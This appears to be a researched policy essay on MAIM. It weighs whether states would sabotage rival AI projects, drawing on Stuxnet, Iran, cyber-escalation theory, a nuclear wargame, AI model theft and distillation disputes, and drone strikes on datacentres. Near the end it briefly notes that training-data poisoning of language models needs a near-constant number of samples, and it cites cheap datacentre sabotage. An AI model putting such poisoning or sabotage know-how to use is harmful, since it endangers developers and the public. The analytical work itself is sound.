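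Iran replied with missiles and drones, some aimed at the Gulf datacentres already described, and with more hacking. A group called Handala wiped data and disabled thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to Georgia Tech's *NYT Opinion*, Lindsay considered this sort of disruption normal for a modern conflict, not the start of a new kind of war.

The loss of inspections matters for MAIM because MAIM relies on rivals seeing each other's progress. Before the strikes, outsiders knew the size of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to the nearest hundred grams. Since then they have had to guess where it is.

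### Did sabotage replace open attack, or only come before it?

The first open strikes on Iran's nuclear sites came eighteen years after the sabotage began, and the sabotage may account for some of that delay. According to Sanger, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Will Stuxnet Start Another Arms Race?*, American officials brought Israel into the operation partly to dissuade it from launching its own strike. Lindsay has come to a similar view. His latest book, reviewed in Healey's *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (2026), argues that covert action held Israel back from a preventive war and encouraged Iran to negotiate. On this account, Stuxnet succeeded even though it barely affected enrichment, because it gave Israel a reason to wait and the 2015 agreement followed.

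Aanonsen warns that the record of Stuxnet rests on opaque and selective sources, and many of the people who say it prevented a war are officials who took part in the operation. It is also uncertain whether Israel would have attacked, because its leaders had good reason to make Washington think they would, whether or not they intended to.

The argument that sabotage only postponed Iran's nuclear programme starts from its uranium stocks. By the time of the open attack, Iran had about ten times as much low-enriched uranium as in 2008, plus a stock enriched to 60 per cent that had not existed before 2021. Delay is useful only if it leads to something more lasting. The 2015 agreement might have been that, but it collapsed, and the attackers still had their original motive.

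The timing supports this too. Lindsay concluded in 2013 that cyberattacks are most attractive "when deterrence is intact", meaning when open force looks too dangerous. For years Iran could threaten Israel with Hezbollah's rockets and American bases with its own missiles, and its enemies kept to computer worms, bombs and assassinations. After Iran lost much of that ability in 2024, they moved to air strikes in less than a year. This resembles the stability-instability paradox, but with conventional weapons as the deterrent. Fear of a larger war seems to have limited the conflict to sabotage until that fear receded.

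Sabotage may also have prepared the way for the strikes. Israel's intelligence service opened the June 2025 attack by hitting air defences and missile launchers with drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran. Such agents take years to put in place, and Israel had already been doing covert work inside Iran for years. Iran's responses to sabotage also made it look more threatening. It raised enrichment to 20 per cent after the killing of Fakhrizadeh and to 60 per cent after the Natanz blackout, and by 2025 its uranium enriched to 60 per cent was one of the main arguments for bombing.

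The evidence for the smuggled drones is good, but the second point is weaker, because Iran had been breaking the 2015 limits for more than a year before the explosions of 2020. Postponement fits the whole period best. Sabotage probably took the place of an air strike up to 2015, but nothing about it ruled out a later one.

The Iranian case partly supports MAIM. The Texas article notes that Iran stopped its organised weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack, and until mid-2024 American intelligence judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable bomb. Threats may well have kept Iran from taking the last step for two decades, but they did not prevent it from getting within weeks of having enough material for a bomb. A state deterred from an intelligence recursion in the same way might gather the chips, the researchers and nearly all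 of the methods, then stop just short, leaving its rivals very nervous.

### The Chinese bomb that Washington chose to live with

The United States considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

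President Kennedy was alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American military planners listed options including sabotage by agents, a naval blockade and air strikes, and Taiwan's government proposed commando raids.

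Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He estimated that China could rebuild the known sites in perhaps four or five years if they were bombed, and the United States couldn't be sure it had found every site. He also thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk of war and the political damage. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers rejected an unprovoked attack, though they left open the possibility of striking if war with China broke out for another reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

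The worry about intelligence was justified. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and thought a factory at Baotou was making the plutonium. Debris from the test showed that China had used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had thought was not yet ready. An attack on Baotou alone would have risked a war without hitting the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

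The United States kept photographing Chinese sites from spy planes and satellites, but it is not known to have sabotaged them. This suggests that a state afraid to attack openly will not always turn to sabotage. Part of the reason may be that Washington had few agents inside China and no way to reach a Chinese factory through a computer. A government in that position today would have many more ways to reach such sites.

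Johnson's argument that a Chinese bomb was tolerable would also be much harder to make about superintelligence. MAIM rests on the assumption that governments will see a rival's success as a threat to their survival. If they do, a delay of four or five years will seem well worth having. If they instead see advanced AI as Johnson saw the Chinese bomb, they may hold back as Washington did, but they would also have little reason to threaten sabotage.

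### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its enemies could bomb it without risking their own destruction. It also had no good way to sabotage Israeli or American nuclear facilities as they had sabotaged Natanz, and its cyberattacks fell mostly on companies and banks. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and can sabotage each other. Sabotage between them is therefore probably less likely to lead to air strikes than it was in Iran's case. The ability to retaliate in kind could make either side more careful or double the amount of sabotage, and the Iranian case offers little evidence about which would happen.

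Iran's enrichment was also unusually easy to single out. It took place at a handful of sites, and from 2006 the UN Security Council passed resolutions demanding that Iran suspend it. No such resolution exists against an American or Chinese AI project. Frontier AI work is spread over many companies and datacentres, and much of the same hardware serves hospitals, banks and ordinary users. An attacker would have to hit more sites to stop it and would harm more bystanders, although the largest training runs still depend on a few enormous sites.

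Iran's several hundred kilograms of uranium probably survived the bombing, but someone had to move it or bury it in a tunnel. A finished AI model is far easier to save because its owners can keep copies on ordinary storage drives in several places. An attack after training has ended may therefore destroy the machines but leave the rival with the model.

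## Does conflict below the threshold stay there?

The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme was eventually followed by bombing, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter its attackers. Cyber conflict has escalated less. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, knew of no state that had answered another state's cyberattack with a military strike, even though such attacks had cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter and disrupted British hospitals. The nearest case they found was an Israeli strike on a building used by Hamas hackers, but Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave enough warning for the building to be empty.

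Whether states would show the same restraint over AI projects depends on why they have shown it so far.

### Why rivals keep some fights small

Jon Lindsay, the Stuxnet scholar quoted earlier, and the political scientist Erik Gartzke applied the stability-instability paradox to computer networks in *Coercion through Cyberspace*. They argue that states avoid the most dangerous cyberattacks because they fear military retaliation and want to stay connected to the networks they would be damaging. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, so they are common. They call the result "a great deal of provocative friction" (quoted in Leach 2018, *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability*).

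Of these two restraints, the fear of retaliation would provide most of the protection for an AI project. A worm that spread across the internet could hurt the state that released it, but a state that ruined a single training run abroad would normally lose nothing from the damage.

In his 2018 book *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival governments often know about each other's covert operations and help to keep them quiet. If the public never learns of an attack, its leaders can let it pass without looking weak. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew fighters against American aircraft. American officials knew but said nothing in public, because an announcement could have brought demands for war with the Soviet Union.

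Covert sabotage of AI would suit this kind of collusion if both governments could keep it secret. In Korea, the governments involved controlled most of the information. But a large training run belongs to a private company with investors, many employees and outside security contractors, any of whom might talk. An outside security company exposed Stuxnet, and neither the attackers nor Iran had a say. Published red lines would make collusion harder still, because a president who had promised to respond to a certain kind of attack could not easily ignore one that had leaked.

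Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett attribute restraint to habit and shared interest. They call cyber conflict an "agreed competition", in which states design operations to stay below the level of damage that international law would count as an armed attack. Rivals worked out these limits without negotiating, by constantly operating in each other's networks and seeing what the other side would tolerate. US Cyber Command adopted a similar idea in 2018, when it decided to confront adversaries routinely in their own networks instead of saving its capabilities for a crisis.

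If this is right, a steady level of hostile activity might help keep the peace, and a defender of MAIM could say that early, mild sabotage would teach each side the other's limits. But the rivals would need practice, and while they have decades of experience with espionage, they have hardly any with sabotaged training runs. The attack that mattered most might be one of the first. The victim would also have to recognise the sabotage to learn from it. Fischerkeller and Harknett apply their theory only to competition short of armed conflict.

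### When hacking calms a crisis and when it makes one worse

Healey and Jervis think such explanations fit the decades since the Cold War but will hold only if the next few decades are similar. They describe four mechanisms, one calming and three dangerous.

Cyber operations can calm a conflict, an effect called *pressure release*. This works in times of general peace, or when all sides strongly want to limit the conflict. In June 2019 Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute because they might have caused about 150 casualties, and allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond violently. Surveys by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider help explain why this can work. Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the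 same damage.

With a *spark*, cyber conflict itself starts the crisis. This becomes more likely as attacks intensify and countries depend more on their networks, especially if each side believes the other started the conflict. According to American intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he was convinced that the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records, were an American operation. American hackers later disrupted Russia's main centre for online propaganda.

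Healey and Jervis show that the US military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. That growth is better evidence of preparation than of conflict, and some of it was inevitable as more of the world went online. Their comparison of two elections is more persuasive. In 2008 Chinese hackers broke into both presidential campaigns and only collected information. In 2016 Russia used equally ordinary methods to steal emails and then released them to influence the vote.

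*Pull out the big guns* covers crises that begin for some other reason, such as a territorial dispute. When states face the prospect of a major war, they use cyber weapons they had been saving and worry less about whether the weapons will work or what using them will reveal. Their victims are also more willing to respond with force.

The *escalation inversion* also needs an acute crisis, but here the cyberattacks, or the fear of them, push the crisis towards war. A hack seems bloodless and reversible, so a leader may try one in a situation where they would rule out a missile strike. Secret access to a network may disappear once the enemy fixes the flaw, which is a reason to use it quickly. If both sides think moving first brings an advantage, waiting looks dangerous. Healey and Jervis compare this with the mobilisation timetables of 1914. They also find the survey results more worrying than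 Kreps and Schneider do, because a rival who expects Americans to react mildly to a cyberattack has more reason to launch one.

Russia hacked the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used, about an hour before invading Ukraine in 2022. Moscow had already chosen war, so the episode shows that states attack networks early in a war, but not that such attacks cause wars.

An approaching intelligence recursion could create an acute crisis even without any other dispute. If Chinese officials believed that an American project was months from superintelligence, its progress alone would give them a reason to act at once. Cheap AI hacking might ease the pressure to use secret access before it disappears, but the project's timetable would still press them to act.

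### What the incident counts show

Much of this research relies on a dataset that Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled, which lists cyber incidents between pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2014 and rates their severity from 1 to 10. Leach notes that no incident scored above 5. In later work with Benjamin Jensen, Valeriano and Maness found that rivals mostly responded to low-level incidents, and answered in kind to check the intrusion without trying to outdo the other side.

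Leach used the dataset to test whether nuclear deterrence encourages cyber conflict. He compared the severity of incidents between rivals that both had threatening nuclear arsenals with the severity of other incidents, controlling for factors such as shared borders and long-standing rivalry. He concluded that the paradox extends to cyber conflict.

The test can't establish that. The paradox predicts that nuclear rivals will have more low-level conflict, but Leach measured how severe each incident was, which he acknowledges is not the ideal measure. Two states could have a few serious incidents or many trivial ones. Nuclear states also tend to have the best hackers. And the data end before Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid and NotPetya, Russian malware that did damage around the world in 2017.

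The dataset is more useful as evidence of restraint. In fourteen years of hacking between rivals, no incident that became public scored in the top half of the scale.

Physical sabotage is a harder test, because fires and explosions can easily kill people. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has apparently run a sabotage campaign across Europe, often through people hired online for small sums. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press keeps a broader list that includes cyberattacks, vandalism and propaganda. By December 2025, the list contained 145 incidents that Western officials blamed on Russia or its allies.

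These figures depend on what officials suspect and choose to announce, and some of the events may have been accidents. Finnish prosecutors charged officers of a tanker whose anchor damaged undersea cables in December 2024. The crew denied doing it deliberately, and a Helsinki court dismissed the case in 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction. Even so, the rise from 3 to 34 is too steep for better reporting alone to explain.

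European governments responded with arrests, sanctions and expulsions. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used to supply Ukraine. Poland blamed two Ukrainians working for Russian intelligence and closed the last Russian consulate in the country, but did not use force. The conflict grew more than tenfold in two years but stayed below the threshold, much as Snyder would predict for nuclear-armed opponents.

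In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at freight depots in Germany, Britain and Poland. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service said that only luck had kept the German parcel from igniting in flight. According to the New York Times, American officials feared that Russia was planning similar attacks on cargo planes bound for the United States, and senior aides to President Biden warned the Kremlin directly. If a plane had crashed, the operation might well have counted as an act of war.

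### A wargame in which both sides could disable each other

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied how people behave when a cyberattack could disable a rival's most important system. Between 2018 and 2020 they ran a wargame with 115 teams, whose 580 players ranged from students to a former head of state. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed border region. Most teams then played a more severe scenario, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

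The researchers randomly assigned each team an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a secret way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour could do the same to the team.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (milder scenario) | Hacked the rival's command system (severe scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (severe scenario) |
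|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30%* | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30%* | 0% |

*The two groups combined. The researchers had given these teams no exploit, but some wrote one into their plans anyway.

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the severe one, about eight of 97 teams did, judging from the percentages, and all of those eight had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, that would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The exploit therefore probably made nuclear use more likely, though eight teams are too few to measure by how much.

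In the milder scenario, most players on the teams with only a vulnerability said it made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, because they doubted the weapons would work. Many scholars had expected vulnerable states to panic and strike first. Confidence in the exploit was more dangerous than the vulnerability. In the severe scenario, 43 teams planned to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included hacking the command system. Of those 39, 19 combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players said they had chosen the hack because it seemed less likely to escalate the conflict.

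Vulnerability led some teams to give junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision, so that they could still retaliate. Either step would make an accidental launch more likely.

The teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability were in a position much like the one MAIM describes. Each side could disable something the other depended on, and each knew it. In the severe scenario, 92 per cent of these teams attacked anyway. Schneider and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, being vulnerable to a cyberattack may not deter a state from launching one.

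This counts against MAIM, although the comparison isn't exact. The players had been invaded and feared an imminent nuclear strike, so the hack looked like self-defence. They also had no live opponent and made only one move in each scenario, so the game could not show whether one attack would lead to another. The exploit was deliberately more powerful than a real one would probably be. In the milder scenario, which is closer to the present US-China rivalry, fewer than half of the teams that had only an exploit used it.

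The results also bear on James Fearon's argument, described earlier, that doubts about penetrated networks make states more cautious. The vulnerable players did become more cautious, but they knew they were vulnerable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that secret cyberattacks could have the opposite effect. A state that didn't know its forces were compromised might enter a confrontation that both sides expected to win.

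### Could the victim deter the sabotage?

Sabotage might stay at a low level, or never start, because the saboteur fears retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney think this fear is the biggest problem with MAIM's threats. The 2018 US nuclear posture review warned about severe cyberattacks, so Chinese leaders would have to weigh the risk of American dominance through AI against the risk of nuclear war, and might decide that dominance was the lesser danger. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects and concealing their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines.

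A nuclear threat of this kind has the credibility problem that troubled NATO during the Cold War, since few people would believe that an American president would start a nuclear war over a failed training run. The threat would be more believable after an attack that blacked out a region or killed many people. It would therefore discourage the most destructive sabotage but do little to prevent the mild, deniable kind, as the paradox predicts.

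That outcome would keep the peace, but it might not stop anyone from building superintelligence. In his review for IAPS, Delaney lists possible Chinese attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training runs to unattributed sabotage (such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables), assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear detonations. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

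His estimates for the three steps described earlier, 70, 60 and 60 per cent, also imply a figure that he doesn't state. The chance that China delays American AI by at least six months and the United States refuses to back down is

*0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 17 per cent.*

A refusal would not necessarily lead to war. The United States might move the work to underground datacentres or spread it over many sites. But a one in six chance of a refusal is high for a confrontation between nuclear powers, even if the estimate rests on one analyst's guesses.

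Delaney gives two reasons to hope such a confrontation would stay limited. China would probably start small, which would leave time to negotiate. Vague limits can also deter. NATO has no precise rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft or drone, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew intrusions would go unpunished.

Starting with mild sabotage also has a drawback, because its failure could lead to harsher attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted in the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, write that some leaders may consider missile strikes on datacentres "should these measures falter", meaning the milder forms of sabotage. They add that such strikes are probably unnecessary. But if sabotage only delays a project, as MIRI's essay argues, the milder measures will falter fairly often. A state that believed it was about to lose its independence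 would then be under much more pressure to escalate than a state in an ordinary cyber conflict, which can accept a failed operation and try again next year.

### When the stakes are survival

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examine when that pressure might lead to an attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. They judge a war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, and find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

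MAIM's proponents mostly discuss sabotage of the leader by a state that is behind, but an attack by the leader also makes some sense. A state that already had AGI would have better tools for an attack and could see its advantage shrinking, whereas a state without AGI would be taking on a stronger opponent.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Burdette and Demelash find that the temptation to attack would be greater once one state had AGI than when it was merely close, but MAIM's red lines are meant to apply earlier. CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrived gradually or nobody could observe it. A leading state might then sabotage a rival to protect its own lead and claim to be enforcing a red line.

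Whether conflict stays below the threshold depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI sums up the RAND answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It points out that policymakers who understand how much AI could change the world are better prepared, but also have more reason to consider a preventive attack. MAIM can't avoid this problem, because its threats are credible only if leaders think stopping a rival's superintelligence is worth a serious risk. The more firmly they believe this, the less they can rely on the habits of ordinary cyber conflict to prevent escalation.

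Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

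The Cuban case supports both sides. Fear of a shift in power led Kennedy to accept a risk that no government has taken over a cyberattack. But high stakes did not remove restraint entirely, since he chose a naval blockade over air strikes and the settlement depended on a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, the sort of concealment Carson describes. The blockade also had an advantage that sabotage of AI would often lack, because both governments could see whether the ships had turned back.

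Game theory is less reassuring. In a paper for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race and finds that the players' incentives lead them to sabotage each other. When the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, these could create the conditions for cooperation. As with Tan's model, the result depends on whether states believe that their own restraint would reduce the danger.

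Sabotage of AI projects seems likely to stay below the threshold of open conflict while superintelligence looks distant, but this restraint would probably weaken as a project approached recursive self-improvement. No cyberattack so far has aimed to stop another state from dominating the world, so the lack of escalation to date is weak evidence of how states would act at that later stage.

A conflict over Taiwan could end the restraint sooner. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney adds that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. Datacentres could then become targets in a war that began over something else, even if years of covert sabotage had not led to one.

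## What pressure short of war do AI projects already face, and which countries bear it?

Datacentres have already been targets in two wars, neither of which began over AI. Outside those wars, American and Chinese AI projects face pressure from rivals, who steal or copy their work, gain access to systems they depend on, and restrict their supply of chips. Governments and companies have documented many such cases, but almost no deliberate damage to AI projects, which is what states would threaten under MAIM.

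### Theft and copying

The best publicly documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding also founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's system from one of the company's documents: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

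In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of both economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice described the theft as being for China's benefit in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But in August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Prosecutors had the files and the business plan, but the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding's sentence for trade secret theft was one day short of a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

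There is even less evidence about hacking. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the security company CrowdStrike ranked hackers affiliated with China as the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. It also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. Anthropic said the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to Anthropic's systems.

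China is a victim too. In February 2026 an anonymous account began selling what it said was over 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. Yee (2026) reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that experts thought the samples genuine and that the intruder seemed to have gone unnoticed for months. CNN could not verify where the data came from, and nobody has publicly identified the thief.

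Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is harder to classify. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Fortune (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

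Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, took up the complaint and alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot credits its own changes to the model's architecture. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that the US Treasury secretary then raised the prospect of sanctions. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, mention a joint advisory from several US agencies. After the advisory, China's commerce ministry promised to retaliate against any penalties. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models.

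The ministry is right that distillation is common. But many Chinese models are open for anyone to use, so an American company doesn't need false accounts to copy them. The dispute is about deception and terms of service, and Anthropic, which supplied most of the figures, has a commercial interest in the outcome. Unlike sabotage, distillation helps a rival keep up without damaging the original model or holding the leader back.

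### Access that could later cause damage

In February 2024, American security agencies and their foreign partners warned about a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon. It had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies judged that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war.

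China's national computer virus centre replied that American agencies had invented the story. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security similarly accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, which it said could have disrupted communications, finance and electricity.

None of these targets was an AI project. An AI datacentre needs a lot of power and cooling water, so the same access could shut one down, but doing so would probably affect nearby towns too. The more obvious use for this access is in a war over Taiwan.

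The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports a wave of attacks in 2026 on software that the AI industry relies on, which planted backdoors, or hidden ways in, on developers' computers. Google linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. Hackers also stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least some of the attackers wanted money. A backdoor used for theft can later be used for sabotage, and the victim can't tell from the break-in which to expect.

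Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the quality of an intrusion is no longer a clue to who was behind it, now that criminals and lone activists also use AI.

### Economic denial

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. On 8 December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

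Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia GB300 chips, probably to train its models. A US rule on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. By Delaney's six-month standard for Chinese attacks, a licensing rule could slow Moonshot about as much as a successful sabotage campaign would, and the United States can impose such a rule openly.

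China can apply similar pressure. A study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, found that China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical datacentre parts, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Gladstone expects China to delay shipments of generators and transformers if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

Denying China access to American models and chips could also make sabotage more tempting. China has less reason to attack American projects while it can copy them, though IAPS points out that a stolen model is less useful to a country without enough chips to run it. If the United States stopped both copying and chip rentals, China would have fewer ways to keep up, and so more reason to slow American projects down.

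### Has any state sabotaged an AI project?

No public evidence shows that a state has sabotaged a frontier training run. In the nearest American case, officials and datacentre operators told the Gladstone study's researchers about an attack on one component of a leading company's AI datacentre. The attack failed, but it could have closed the whole site for months. The account names neither the company nor the attacker, so the attacker may not have been a state.

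In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in one of its research projects, and it later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The interference was confirmed, but no government was behind it.

Sabotage can be cheap. Gladstone describes one method that would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion datacentre for six months to a year. Help Net Security cites research which found that corrupting a language model during training takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however much data the developer uses. An attacker would therefore need about as many samples to poison a larger model as a smaller one.

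The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no sabotage has happened, because Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years and the MAIM proposal is less than two years old. But the claim that states already sabotage each other's AI projects regularly is a guess.

Ukraine may have destroyed computers that trained a Russian language model, but its attacks were open and took place during a war. Russia damaged a datacentre in Kyiv on 23 September 2026 and then attacked others. Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit three datacentres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex and two sites belonging to other companies, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026).

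The Yandex site at Sasovo held two of the company's three supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* says both had been used to train AI models, including YandexGPT. The third was at another damaged site, and UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* relays an assessment that all three may no longer work. Yandex has not disclosed their condition. On the day of the Sasovo strike, it said it could not confirm whether the equipment there could be restored, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026).

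Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that the strikes would set Russian AI back significantly. Sanctions make the damage worse because Yandex can't easily buy replacement chips. But slowing Russian AI may not have been the aim. President Zelensky presented the attack as a reply in kind, and Tom's Hardware notes that the target at Sasovo may have been a machine-tool factory on the same site.

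A Russian pro-war blogger wrote that Russia and Ukraine had both treated datacentres as an informal red line until Russia crossed it. If so, both sides respected it for more than four years of full-scale war, and Ukraine responded within 15 days of the first breach. That would be mildly encouraging for MAIM, which relies on rivals recognising such limits. But this is one blogger's interpretation, and the two sides may have had better targets earlier in the war.

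### Countries caught in between

When rivals avoid attacking each other directly, much of the pressure falls on the countries that host their datacentres or supply their chips. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Amazon's account in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

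Amazon divides its Emirati datacentres into three zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails, but the drones put two out of action. Several large Emirati banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Two days after the strikes, Amazon reported progress with repairs in the Emirates. But Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) found Amazon datacentres in both countries still offline in mid-September. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently.

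Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon ran work for the US military there. Amazon declined to comment. An American air force contractor said classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data. The damage also casts doubt on the Guards' claim, since Bahrain was the only site that no drone hit directly. They may have claimed a near miss as a success. TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) quotes Iranian media as saying, more vaguely, that the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In these explanations, neither the Guards nor Iranian media mentioned a race to build AI.

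Taiwan faces pressure because it supplies chips. The security company Proofpoint reported that at least three hacking groups aligned with China targeted Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025. Taiwan also depends on undersea cables. A ship can cut these with its anchor, and the crew can then claim it was an accident. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced a ship's Chinese captain to three years in prison for deliberately damaging a cable to the Penghu islands. Such convictions are rare, and a similar prosecution in Finland failed.

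The Netherlands is under pressure from both the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States has pressed the Dutch government since 2018 to keep those machines from China. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of some decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries began to run short. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. These were chips for cars, so the episode has little direct bearing on AI, but it shows how quickly a supplier country can suffer for taking a side.

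Thailand and its neighbours could also lose some business because of the American rule on remote access. They have attracted datacentres partly because Chinese companies rent computing there.

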